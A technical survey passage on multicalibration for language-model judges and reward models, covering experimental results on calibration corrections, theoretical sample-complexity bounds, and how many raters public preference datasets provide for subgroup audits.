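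### Early tests on language models

In the first experiments with language models, Detommaso and colleagues predicted whether a model's answer to a question was correct, rather than whether people preferred it. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts, or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involved mathematics.

They found that the basic algorithm overfits, because many slices contain few examples and their average residuals are mostly noise. Their modified version uses larger slices, such as all predictions in a group below some value, and rescales the predictions in a slice instead of shifting them by a constant. It stops when the error on separate validation data no longer falls, or when the chosen slice is too small.

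The table gives mean squared error, averaged over four language models. "Ordinary calibration" here means replacing each prediction with the average outcome in its bin, without using groups.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Ordinary calibration | Basic algorithm | Modified algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
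| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.203 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The basic algorithm did worse than ordinary calibration on all six datasets. The modified version did better on most of them, but never by more than about 0.005, so ordinary calibration alone gave nearly all of the improvement.

The pattern is similar for calibration within subjects. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the modified algorithm had the lowest calibration error of the methods tested in 10 of 16 subjects. In law, it cut the average squared gap from 0.126 to 0.0085, but a single rescaling of all predictions, regardless of subject, cut it almost as much, to 0.0096.

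### Is the correction necessary?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, argued that ordinary training often produces nearly multicalibrated models. They tested the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer family based on two-player games, running them more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups.

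They also tried isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method that fits one increasing curve from old predictions to new ones and applies it to everyone. The table shows some of their results for the worst group, measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model and data | Uncorrected | Correction algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
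| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT (a small language model), online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet (a neural network), Amazon reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On most of the tabular datasets, multicalibration lowered the worst group's error by at most 0.01 for models that were already well calibrated overall. The exception was a mortgage dataset, where that error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. Multicalibration helped badly calibrated models such as naive Bayes a lot, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much.

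On language and image data, the correction algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, sometimes by half or more. Isotonic regression reduced it in four, and it beat the correction algorithm on the online comments. On the Amazon reviews, the correction algorithm lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%.

The algorithms also need their own data. A neural network usually fits its training examples so closely that few errors remain in them to correct, so the developer has to set some examples aside, which leaves fewer for training the original model. Hansen and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the algorithms' settings. Trying all the settings on 100,000 examples took one to two hours even for simple models. They recommend trying an ordinary calibration method first, then checking the worst group.

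Hansen and colleagues largely defined their groups by features available for each case, so ordinary training could learn how the groups differed. Most reward models aren't told who the rater is, so they can't learn differences between groups of raters who judge the same pairs. Isotonic regression can't help either, because it adjusts equal predictions identically. The objection is therefore much stronger for groups of prompts or response pairs than for groups of raters.

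Later work has looked for better algorithms. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary calibration sometimes gives better multicalibration than holding back data for a separate correction step. It attributes part of the difficulty to the way existing algorithms repeatedly round predictions to a limited set of values.

### Choosing groups that reveal errors

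The algorithm can find an error only if some group in the family separates it from errors in the opposite direction. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied what happens when a developer adds groups purely to find errors that the existing groups miss.

The task was to predict whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, were correct. Some groups were based on topic, and others on features of the reasoning the model wrote before answering, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or considered several plausible answers. Another language model labeled these features.

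A predictor corrected only for topics seemed well calibrated on computer security questions. Among answers it gave a 70% to 80% chance of being correct, the average prediction was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These two rates are imprecise because the second group had only 53 answers and the first had fewer.

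The table gives the mean squared error on questions held out from the correction.

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Everyone together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

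Adding the reasoning groups to the topics reduced the error by 4.5% to 15.0%. The reasoning groups also reduced calibration errors within topics when the algorithm had no topic groups. Unlike the earlier experiments, these show a clear advantage over ordinary calibration on every dataset, and the basic algorithm was enough to get it.

Extra groups don't always improve accuracy, because they can change which corrections the algorithm makes first. Fedorova and colleagues prove that new groups can help only if one of them offers a larger reduction in error than every original group at some step, or if the new groups still have errors above the tolerance once the original groups are corrected. For preference data, which their experiments did not use, this suggests including groups such as "the rater cares strongly about factuality", even if nobody considers them populations that need protection.

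### CallM on pairs of responses

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* comes closest to correcting a preference model. Its judge is Muse-Glimmer-30B, a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and reports its confidence that a person would prefer the first. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers from inside the language model.
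2. Subtract one embedding from the other, and compress the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. Add the judge's reported confidence to this list.
4. Give the list and the human choices to MCGrad, an existing multicalibration method that uses decision trees to search for errors and correct them.

The researchers divided each of five datasets into five parts, keeping all comparisons with the same prompt in the same part. They used four parts to correct the judge and the fifth to test it.

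The table shows the results before and after correction. The error columns show the paper's percentage measure of the worst calibration error for groups defined by response position, relative length, and whether the responses came from the judge's own model family.

| Dataset | Pairs | Position error | Length error | Family error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 12.3 → 2.8 | 22.5 → 5.6 | not measurable | 63% → 69% |
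| Arena (chatbot users' votes) | 53,800 | 16.1 → 3.7 | 16.2 → 4.5 | 16.1 → 2.6 | 63% → 68% |
| PPE (chatbot users' votes) | 10,200 | 15.0 → 5.4 | 16.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 4.8 | 64% → 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 13.1 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 5.2 | 86% → 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 16.2 → 13.5 | 12.0 → 11.9 | 79% → 81% |

CallM reduced the errors by about two thirds or more on the two largest datasets but barely helped on MT-Bench. The paper reports "no strong evidence of miscalibration" after correction in 12 of the 14 cases, but this overstates how well the method did on small datasets. All three MT-Bench cases pass that test with errors between 12 and 13.5, and they also passed before correction, because MT-Bench has so few comparisons that even a large error wouldn't be strong evidence of miscalibration.

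The two failures were for length on the two largest datasets. When the researchers gave the method the position, length and family groups explicitly, both datasets passed, and the length error on PKU fell further, from 5.6 to 2.8.

CallM also reduced the worst error across the position, length and family groups and all their two-way and three-way intersections, from 22.5 to 5.6 on PKU and from 16.2 to 5.1 on Arena. It had the lowest error of the methods compared on all five datasets. The researchers also created 1,000 more groups from the embeddings, without using the labels or predictions, and CallM cut the worst error among these by about half on the median dataset. With a different judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, CallM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 cases.

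The paper explains the higher accuracy with a second theorem. Suppose the corrected judge reverses its original verdict on 10% of pairs, with an average confidence of 65% in the new verdicts. If the corrected judge is calibrated on those pairs, the new verdicts are right 65% of the time and the old ones 35%. Overall accuracy rises by 0.1 × 0.30, or 3 percentage points. The theorem subtracts an allowance from this gain for the remaining calibration error, and it requires the group family to separate pairs by the judge's original verdict.

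These results partly answer the objection of Hansen and colleagues. CallM had lower errors than temperature scaling and Platt scaling, two ordinary calibration methods, in all 14 cases. For length on PKU, Platt scaling reduced the error only from 22.5 to 18.6. Two other multicalibration methods, including the modified algorithm of Detommaso and colleagues, reduced it to 17.7 and 16.9. Their groups were clusters of similar comparisons, which probably didn't separate pairs by which response was longer. So multicalibration alone was not enough, and the choice of groups mattered a great deal.

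The comparison favours CallM because its decision trees could use the embeddings, while temperature and Platt scaling could use only the judge's confidence. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information about the responses rather than from CallM's calibration method. The paper does not compare CallM with an ordinary classifier trained on the same inputs, which would have helped separate the two effects. It also leaves out isotonic regression, which did well for Hansen and colleagues.

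### From groups of pairs to groups of raters

CallM corrects a judge's pairwise probabilities. The paper leaves scoring single responses and ranking several responses to future work, so its results don't show that a reward model that gives each response one score can keep the benefits of the correction.

Its groups also describe pairs, and its labels come from different kinds of judgement. For MT-Bench, the researchers replaced the annotators' individual votes on each pair with the majority vote. RewardBench's labels are based on manually verified correctness. The Arena and PPE labels are individual users' votes, but the correction does not distinguish between users.

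A judge can therefore pass all of these tests and still be wrong about groups of raters who disagree about the same pairs. Any model without information about the raters can make this error. To correct it, the developer would have to give the algorithm features of each user, such as age, and then test the result on users whose votes were not used to fit it.

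## How much data does a guarantee over many subgroups need?

Checking a fixed preference model on tens of thousands of overlapping groups takes only about four times as many comparisons from each group as checking it on one. The size of the smallest group matters much more than the number of groups. Learning a multicalibrated model takes more data than checking one, and the worst-case amount rises steeply as groups get smaller.

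### Checking a fixed model

Suppose a developer has a finished preference model and a fresh random sample of comparisons, with the responses in a fixed order. For each group in G, she wants to estimate how often its members choose the first response and compare this rate with the model's average prediction.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate can stray. If we average n independent values that are each 0 or 1, the average misses the true rate by more than α with a probability of at most 2 × exp(−2nα²). To keep this probability below δ, she needs

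n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2α²)

comparisons from the group, where log is the natural logarithm. With α = δ = 0.05, that is about 740.

With many groups, any one of the estimates could be off. The probability that at least one of them fails is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, however the groups overlap. This is the union bound. It allows each group a failure probability of δ/|G|, where |G| is the number of groups. A group with mass γ supplies about a share γ of a random sample, so the total number of comparisons is about

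log(2|G|/δ) / (2α²γ),

where γ is the mass of the smallest group.

Ten yes-or-no attributes have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, counting the whole population as one. Checking them all takes about 2,900 comparisons from each group, compared with 740 for a single group. The extra groups require relatively few additional comparisons because each comparison counts towards many groups. A rater with ten recorded attributes belongs to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conjunctions. Twenty attributes have 3.5 billion conjunctions, but checking them takes only about 5,100 comparisons per group.

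A tenfold smaller group, by contrast, needs a sample ten times as large:

| Smallest group | Mass | Total comparisons for that group alone | Total for all conjunctions of at least that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 1,500 | 5,900 |
| Women over 65 without a degree | 6% | 12,300 | 48,900 |
| A group of one in a hundred | 1% | 74,000 | 293,000 |
| All ten attributes specified | 0.1% | 755,000 | 3 million |

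The last row assumes ten independent attributes that each split the population in half, so each full intersection contains 1/1,024 of the population. To check one small group, the developer could recruit raters from it directly instead of drawing a large random sample. But this doesn't help her check all 1,024 full intersections, because no rater belongs to two of them and each needs its own 2,900 comparisons.

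These totals are approximate. Some groups will turn up less often than expected, which can add about a tenth to the totals. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives lower figures of about 380 comparisons for one group and 2,400 per group for all the conjunctions. The formula treats the model's average prediction for each group as known, since computing it takes no human choices. If the developer has to estimate it from the same comparisons, the worst-case number is four times as large. The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, which is wrong if one rater supplies many of them.

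Multicalibration requires a check at each predicted value. If we sort predictions into 20 bands, the 59,049 conjunctions become 1.2 million slices, and each slice needs about 3,500 comparisons. A group whose predictions are spread evenly over the bands then needs about 70,000 comparisons, 24 times as many as for multiaccuracy. Nearly all of the increase comes from splitting the group into 20 bands.

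### Learning takes more data than checking

The union bound works because the developer fixed the model before she drew the sample. A learner uses the sample to choose the model, so the model can fit noise in the sample.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how many comparisons the best possible learner needs in the worst case. It defines the multicalibration error ε as the largest value, over all groups, of a group's ECE multiplied by its mass.

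About ε⁻³ comparisons are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration with error ε, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the number of groups grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε. Calibration on the whole population needs only about ε⁻², because a model that always predicts the overall rate is calibrated, and estimating that rate to within ε takes about ε⁻² comparisons. With ε = 0.05, the formulas give 8,000 and 400. They leave out constants, so they are useful for comparing requirements but not for deciding how much data to buy.

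To see why about ε⁻³ comparisons are enough, suppose the model can predict only K different values. Rounding to the nearest one adds an error of up to about 1/K, and with n comparisons, sampling noise at the K values adds about √(K/n). If K = 1/ε and n = K/ε² = ε⁻³, both errors are about ε. For ε = 0.05, that means 20 predicted values with 400 comparisons each.

The learner in the paper goes through the comparisons one at a time, predicts each choice before seeing it, and then updates its rule. Its final output is a mixture of all the rules it used along the way, so it can give the same rater and pair different probabilities on different occasions. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) takes up the question of whether a model with fixed predictions can match this. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, reports that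 it can, with about

ε⁻³ + log|G| / ε²

comparisons. The number of groups affects only the second term, and only through its logarithm. For the 59,049 conjunctions and ε = 0.05, that term adds 4,400 to the 8,000.

Earlier methods had much worse guarantees. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts them all to the same error measure:

| Method | Rate | With ε = 0.1 | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
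| Correction algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | ε⁻⁷ | 10 million | Fixed |
| Algorithm of Gopalan and colleagues | ε⁻⁸ | 100 million | Fixed |
| Boosting, 2023 | ε⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion | Fixed |
| Online and game-based algorithms, 2022–2023 | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 | Random |
| Online algorithm from 2025 | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | Random |

These are upper limits on what each method needs, and the conversion may have inflated some of them. The correction algorithm may therefore need fewer than 10 million comparisons on ordinary data.

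Some papers report squared calibration gaps, which makes the rate look better without reducing the data needed. If ε is the average squared gap, the rate is ε^(−3/2) instead of the ε^(−3) for unsquared gaps. A gap of 0.05 is a squared gap of 0.0025, and both formulas give 8,000.

All these rates assume that the model can use the features that define the groups, so they don't apply to rater-blind models when the groups consist of raters.

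### When a small family needs less

If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, a learner needs fewer than ε⁻³ comparisons once ε is small enough. The groups divide all cases into at most 2^|G| cells, where two cases share a cell if they belong to exactly the same groups. The learner can predict the average choice in each cell, which takes about 2^|G| / ε² comparisons.

The conjunctions of ten attributes produce 1,024 cells, so the cell method needs less data than the ε⁻³ rate only if ε is below about 0.001. Its predictions also ignore everything about the prompt and the responses that isn't used to define the groups. If the groups are based only on raters, the method predicts the same probability for every pair of responses shown to a given type of rater, which is useless for scoring responses.

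### Why no learner can always do better

To prove that ε⁻³ comparisons are necessary, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a problem that is hard for every learner. The problem has m equally common types of case, where m is roughly 1/ε. The true rate at which people choose the first response rises in steps from type to type. At every second type, a hidden bit determines whether the rate stays level or rises by a tiny amount proportional to 1/m. The permitted bit patterns come from an error-correcting code, so any two differ in at least an eighth of their bits.

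The proof then has three steps:

1. A multicalibrated model must be accurate. Since the true rates only climb, any predicted value v is too high for all the types up to some point on the staircase and too low for all the types after it. A group that ended exactly at this point would keep the two kinds of error from cancelling. The family doesn't contain a separate group for every such point, but weighted sums of its groups approximate all of them. The model's average distance from the true rates is therefore at most its multicalibration error times a multiple of log m.
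2. An accurate model reveals the hidden bits. The staircases for any two patterns differ by an average amount proportional to 1/m. If the model's error is well below that, only one pattern fits its predictions best.
3. Finding the right pattern takes many comparisons. The number of patterns is exponential in m, so identifying one requires an amount of information proportional to m. A single comparison supplies at most about 1/m² of it, because the patterns change the rates so little. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates information to the chance of guessing correctly, then implies that the learner needs about m / (1/m²) = m³ comparisons. Since m is roughly 1/ε, this is ε⁻³ up to logarithmic factors.

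The number of groups in this construction grows only as the fourth power of log(1/ε), so even a fairly small family of groups can make the required sample size grow as 1/ε³. The staircase could plausibly arise in real preference data. For example, people might choose the longer reply at a rate that rises steadily with the difference in length. The hidden bits are artificial, though, and the theorem does not establish how much data is needed for typical preferences.

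### What this implies for small groups

Because ε is weighted by mass, a developer who wants an error of at most α inside every group of mass γ has to set ε = αγ. The worst-case rate is then 1/(αγ)³. With α = 0.05, this gives about 37 million comparisons for a group with 6% of the population and 8 billion for a group with 1%.

This worst-case conversion can greatly overstate the requirement. Setting ε = 0.003 for the 6% group also requires a calibration error of 0.003 on the whole population, far stricter than the 0.05 the developer wanted.

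For the full intersections of ten balanced attributes, each with a mass of 1/1,024, the conversion gives more than 8 trillion comparisons at α = 0.05. The cell method needs about 2,100 comparisons in each of the 1,024 cells, or 2.2 million in total, to estimate every cell's rate to within 0.05. Every conjunction, and every slice of one, is made up of whole cells, so its error is also at most 0.05. Adding features of the prompt and the pair would multiply the number of cells and narrow the difference between the two totals.

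### Asking for less, or for more

Calibrated multiaccuracy, which adds only overall calibration to multiaccuracy, takes less data than multicalibration. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) were the first to prove this, in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*.

Their learner saves data by rounding at random. If a score of 0.63 lies between the permitted values 0.6 and 0.7, it becomes 0.6 with probability 0.7 and 0.7 with probability 0.3, so the average stays at 0.63. With carefully spaced values, the calibration error from rounding to K of them falls from about 1/K to about 1/K². The learner can then manage with fewer values, and the rate improves to

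ε^(−5/2) + log|G| / ε².

A model with fixed predictions needs more data. The first term becomes (log|G|)^(1/3) × ε^(−8/3), which Lu and colleagues showed is unavoidable for a wide range of family sizes. The method that achieves this rate may also take exponential time, while the randomised one is efficient. The fixed model's advantage over multicalibration shrinks as the family grows and vanishes when log|G| reaches about 1/ε.

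If raters score responses on a scale, a developer might also want to predict how widely the scores spread, because two groups with the same average score can differ in spread. If raters choose between two responses, predicting the probability of each choice is enough, because it determines the variance.

Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, study such linked quantities and first show that multicalibration for variance alone is sometimes impossible. Suppose everyone gives one response a 1 and another a 2. The variance is zero for each response, so a model that is correct within each group must predict zero for both. But the scores across all cases with a prediction of zero are an equal mixture of 1s and 2s, which has a variance of 1/4. If the model also predicts the mean, the two responses no longer share a prediction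 and the conflict disappears.

For k linked properties, the number of comparisons needed grows as ε^(−(k+2)), so predicting a mean and a variance takes about ε⁻⁴ comparisons. The proof extends the staircase to a k-dimensional grid with about (1/ε)^k hidden bits, and each comparison still provides about ε² of the information needed to determine one bit.

The table compares the leading terms for ε = 0.01 and the 59,049 conjunctions, without constants or other logarithmic factors. The term log|G| / ε² adds another 110,000 to every row except the first.

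| Requirement | Rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random predictions | ε^(−5/2) | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed predictions | (log\|G\|)^(1/3) × ε^(−8/3) | 480,000 |
| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration for mean and variance | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| Multicalibration for mean, variance and skewness | ε⁻⁵ | 10 billion |

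### Infinite families

Some families contain infinitely many groups, such as "raters older than t" for every age t. The logarithm of the number of groups is then infinite, so the VC dimension replaces it. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the family can split in every possible way.

The age family has a VC dimension of 1. For any single rater, it has a group that includes them and a group that excludes them, but no group includes the younger of two raters and excludes the older. Groups defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of ten features have a VC dimension of 11. A finite family with VC dimension d has at least 2^d groups, so d can't exceed 15 for the conjunctions of ten attributes.

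According to Okoroafor, a learner with unlimited computing time can meet the guarantee for a family with VC dimension d using about ε⁻³ + d/ε² examples. It works through a long list of groups that represents the whole family. A practical learner would instead call a search procedure to find the group that best fits a set of weighted examples, which raises the requirement to about d/ε³. If ε = 0.05 and d = 100, the two formulas give 48,000 and 800,000. Okoroafor proved that a learner that relies on this procedure can't avoid the higher requirement when d is at least about 1/ε, provided that it makes a reasonable number of calls. The requirement for the best earlier method of this kind grew as ε⁻⁷.

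If somebody else's model uses m predicted values, about (d + m)/ε² comparisons are enough to estimate its multicalibration error, but the search for the worst group can be very slow. The error adds up the absolute gaps at all m values, and the search procedure can only handle sums in which the sign of each gap is fixed in advance. There are 2^m ways to choose the signs, or about a million for m = 20. Okoroafor proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the error closely, even when the search procedure is fast. For some families of groups, it is therefore computationally easier to train a multicalibrated model than to measure the error of an existing one.

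### Predicting the winner in every group

A developer who only needs to predict which response a rater will choose can aim for multi-group learning. This requires a single predictor whose error rate in every group is close to that of the best rule in a fixed class H for that group. H might contain rules such as "choose the longer reply" and "choose the reply with more sources". Different groups can have different best rules, which may conflict where the groups overlap.

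Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, showed that about

(VC dimension of G + VC dimension of H) / ε²

comparisons are enough, and that no learner can always manage with fewer under mild conditions on the two classes. The rate has a square instead of a cube. A guess about the winner has only two possible values, so the learner doesn't have to get many predicted probabilities right. Relying on a search procedure costs no extra data here, although the procedure has to search over groups and rules jointly.

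Here too, ε is weighted by mass. Bounding the error inside groups of mass γ instead multiplies the data needed by 1/γ². Okoroafor reduces this factor to 1/γ for families in which each case belongs to a limited number of groups that the learner can list. Conjunctions of attributes qualify, since a rater with ten recorded attributes belongs to 1,024 of them. For a group with 6% of the population, this reduces the data needed by a factor of about 17.

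Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, analyse a learner for finite families whose guarantee adapts to the size of each group. Its excess error in a group of mass γ is at most about

√(log(|H| × |G|) / (nγ)),

where nγ is the number of comparisons the group is expected to supply. With 100,000 comparisons, 100 rules and 59,049 groups, this is about 0.05 for a group with 6% of the population and 0.02 for one with half, apart from constants. They also show that the dependence on the number of groups can't be improved in general.

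Much less data is needed if every group has a rule in H that is always right for that group. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proved that the number of comparisons is then proportional to 1/(γε), up to a logarithmic factor, even for infinite families with a finite VC dimension. For ε = 0.05, replacing ε² with ε reduces this number by a factor of 20.

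Protecting all the groups at once still carries a small penalty. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) showed that the error can fall in proportion to 1/n for a group chosen before anyone sees the data, but in general only in proportion to log n / n for the worst group chosen afterwards. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) bounds the penalty by a multiple of (log n)², whatever the number of groups. This is possible because each group is assumed to have its own perfect rule, so adding groups makes the assumption stronger. The result also depends on a random sample. If the cases are arbitrary and the learner has to predict one missing label from all the others, the penalty can grow in proportion to the number of groups, up to about √n.

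Perfect rules are unrealistic for preference data, because they would require all members of a group to make the same choice on each pair. The weaker condition of Sun and colleagues holds if some rule in H picks the majority's choice on every pair the group judges, and the majority always exceeds one half by some fixed margin. A group that splits at least 70–30 on every pair could qualify, but one that splits almost evenly on some pairs would not. The learner gets the faster rate on groups that qualify and the slower rate on the rest, without being told which groups qualify.

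Even a perfect result of this kind does not show that a reward model is calibrated. The guess is the same whether a group chooses a reply 55% or 95% of the time, but the model's score difference between the two replies should be much larger in the second case.

### When groups shrink to individuals

In the extreme, each rater could be a group of her own. Ardeshir and colleagues note that a family of single points has a VC dimension of only 1, so the difficulty is the small mass of each group, not the richness of the family. With 10,000 equally active raters, each has a mass of 0.01%. Checking the model's average error to within 0.05 for every rater would take about 2,600 comparisons per rater, or 26 million in total. A guarantee weighted by mass would not need this much data, but any model would satisfy it at a tolerance of 0.05, because no rater's weighted error could exceed 0.0001.

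We could go further and make each case its own group, where a case is one rater judging one pair of responses to one prompt. Suppose no case appears twice in the data, and consider two possible populations. In the first, every rater is undecided about every pair and chooses the first response with probability 0.5. In the second, every rater has a firm preference on every pair, and the probability of choosing the first response is 1 for a random half of the cases and 0 for the other half.

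A sample from either population looks like fair coin tosses, so no audit can tell the two apart. But a model that always predicts 0.5 is exactly right about every case in the first population and off by 0.5 on every case in the second.

Weighting error by mass isn't enough for the guarantee to hold if the family contains every possible collection of cases. One such collection is all the cases in the second population whose true probability is 1. Its mass is one half, so the model's weighted error on it is 0.25. When there are infinitely many possible cases, such a family has infinite VC dimension. Okoroafor proved that estimating a model's multicalibration error to within ε takes at least about √d / ε² comparisons, where d is the family's VC dimension, so the number needed grows without limit as d does.

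## How fine can subgroups be with the raters that real datasets have?

Public preference datasets have enough raters for rough checks on most broad categories, such as women or graduates, and on some pairs of categories, but on hardly any three-way intersections. The number of people is the limit, because more comparisons from the same person add little information. Estimates for a small group can use data from other groups, but this makes an unusual group look more typical than it is.

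### Datasets that record who the raters are

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All of them filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 went on to talk to chatbots and score the responses. *PRISM-X* (2026) still counts PRISM among the few datasets suited to learning personal preferences.

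*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) released the safety ratings used in the studies of intersections described earlier. The dataset has two parts, each named after the number of conversations it contains. Its raters judged single conversations rather than pairs of responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, in which raters chose the best of four responses.

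| Dataset | Raters | Judgements per rater | Attributes | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median 19 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | Prolific; samples of about 300 each in the UK and US matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity; quotas by country elsewhere |
| DICES-990 | 173 | Average 417 | Age, gender, ethnicity, country | Pool from the US and India |
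| DICES-350 | 123 | 350 | Age, gender, ethnicity | US pool, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median 67 | Include age, gender, ethnicity and country | Data-labelling platform in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India; a subset of 2,215 balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |

The DICES figures include raters whose work the researchers later judged unreliable, 13 in the larger part and 19 in the smaller, DICES-350. Excluding those 19 removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters, so quality control can shrink an already small group.

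Newer datasets don't always record more about their raters. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, mentions broad user categories only as data that future versions may collect.

The datasets also differ in how many people judge the same item. Every DICES-350 rater judged every conversation, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so two groups rarely judge the same pair, and a difference between them may reflect what they asked about as well as what they prefer. Kirk and colleagues did find some clusters of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

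### Why more comparisons can't replace more raters

Suppose we want to know how often a group chooses the longer reply. If one of its members likes long replies, her tenth comparison will probably resemble her first nine, so we learn less from it than from a comparison by someone new.

Let N raters make m comparisons each, and let ρ be the correlation between two choices by the same rater. The variance of the group's average choice is then larger than it would be with Nm independent comparisons, by a factor of

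1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of comparisons by it gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative.

A 1% group in a pool of 1,500 has 15 raters. The table compares how much information their comparisons provide if ρ = 0.3 with how much 150 raters provide by making one comparison each. The margins of error are for a rate near one half.

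| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Equivalent independent comparisons | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 15 | ±0.25 |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 41 | ±0.15 |
| 15 | 19 (PRISM's median) | 285 | 45 | ±0.15 |
| 15 | 67 (Community Alignment's median) | 1,005 | 48 | ±0.14 |
| 15 | No limit | No limit | 50 | ±0.14 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 150 | ±0.08 |

As m grows, the equivalent number of independent ratings approaches N/ρ. In DICES-350, ten raters in one combination of age and ethnicity supply 3,500 ratings, but at ρ = 0.3 these are equivalent to only about 33 independent ratings.

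A larger dataset can therefore be less informative about people than a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues list 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters for the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. If the raters in each dataset had shared the work equally, these comparisons would count as about 380 independent ones at ρ = 0.3, and PRISM's 27,172 as about 4,200. The true figure for the data of Bai and colleagues is probably lower, because a few crowdworkers made most of the comparisons.

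The value of 0.3 is an assumption. It would be about right if half the group chose the longer reply 77% of the time and the other half 23% of the time. *PEBS* estimates how generously each PRISM participant scores responses. Differences in generosity account for about a fifth of the variance left after a pooled prediction, which suggests a correlation of roughly 0.2 between scores. But a generous rater gives both responses in a pair higher scores, so the correlation between choices could be quite different. At ρ = 0.2, the best possible margin for 15 raters is ±0.11.

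These figures assume a fixed response order. Randomizing the order would bring ρ close to zero and make the margin look much better, but only because randomizing hides the raters' tastes, as it does in tests of multiaccuracy.

Testing a model reduces the number of raters further, because the developer has to keep some people out of the training data. *PEBS* held out 278 participants to test its reward model, so a group with 1% of the raters would have had about three people in the test.

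### Counting the intersections in PRISM

With PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per rater and ρ = 0.3, a group of 100 raters has a margin of about ±0.06. A group of that size is a reasonable minimum for an audit that looks for errors of 0.1 or more in one group. An audit of many groups at once needs wider margins to allow for chance findings, so it needs more raters per group to detect errors of the same size.

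We can estimate how many groups in PRISM are this large by using the published counts for age, gender, ethnicity, education and region of birth, and assuming that these attributes are independent. We leave out "prefer not to say". For example, 757 of the 1,500 participants are men and 454 are aged 25 to 34, so we expect 1,500 × (757/1,500) × (454/1,500), or about 229 men of that age.

| Type of group | Number of groups | Groups with at least 100 raters |
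|---|---|---|
| One category | 35 | 22 |
| Two categories from different attributes | 476 | 42 |
| Three categories from different attributes | 3,124 | 8 |

All eight three-way groups consist of White participants, such as White women with a bachelor's degree. No two-way group that specifies another ethnicity reaches 100 participants either. The largest are Black men and Hispanic men, with about 62 each.

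Women over 65 without a degree, who made up 6% of raters in the earlier illustration, would make up only 1.4% of PRISM, or about 21 people. Their margin would be ±0.12.

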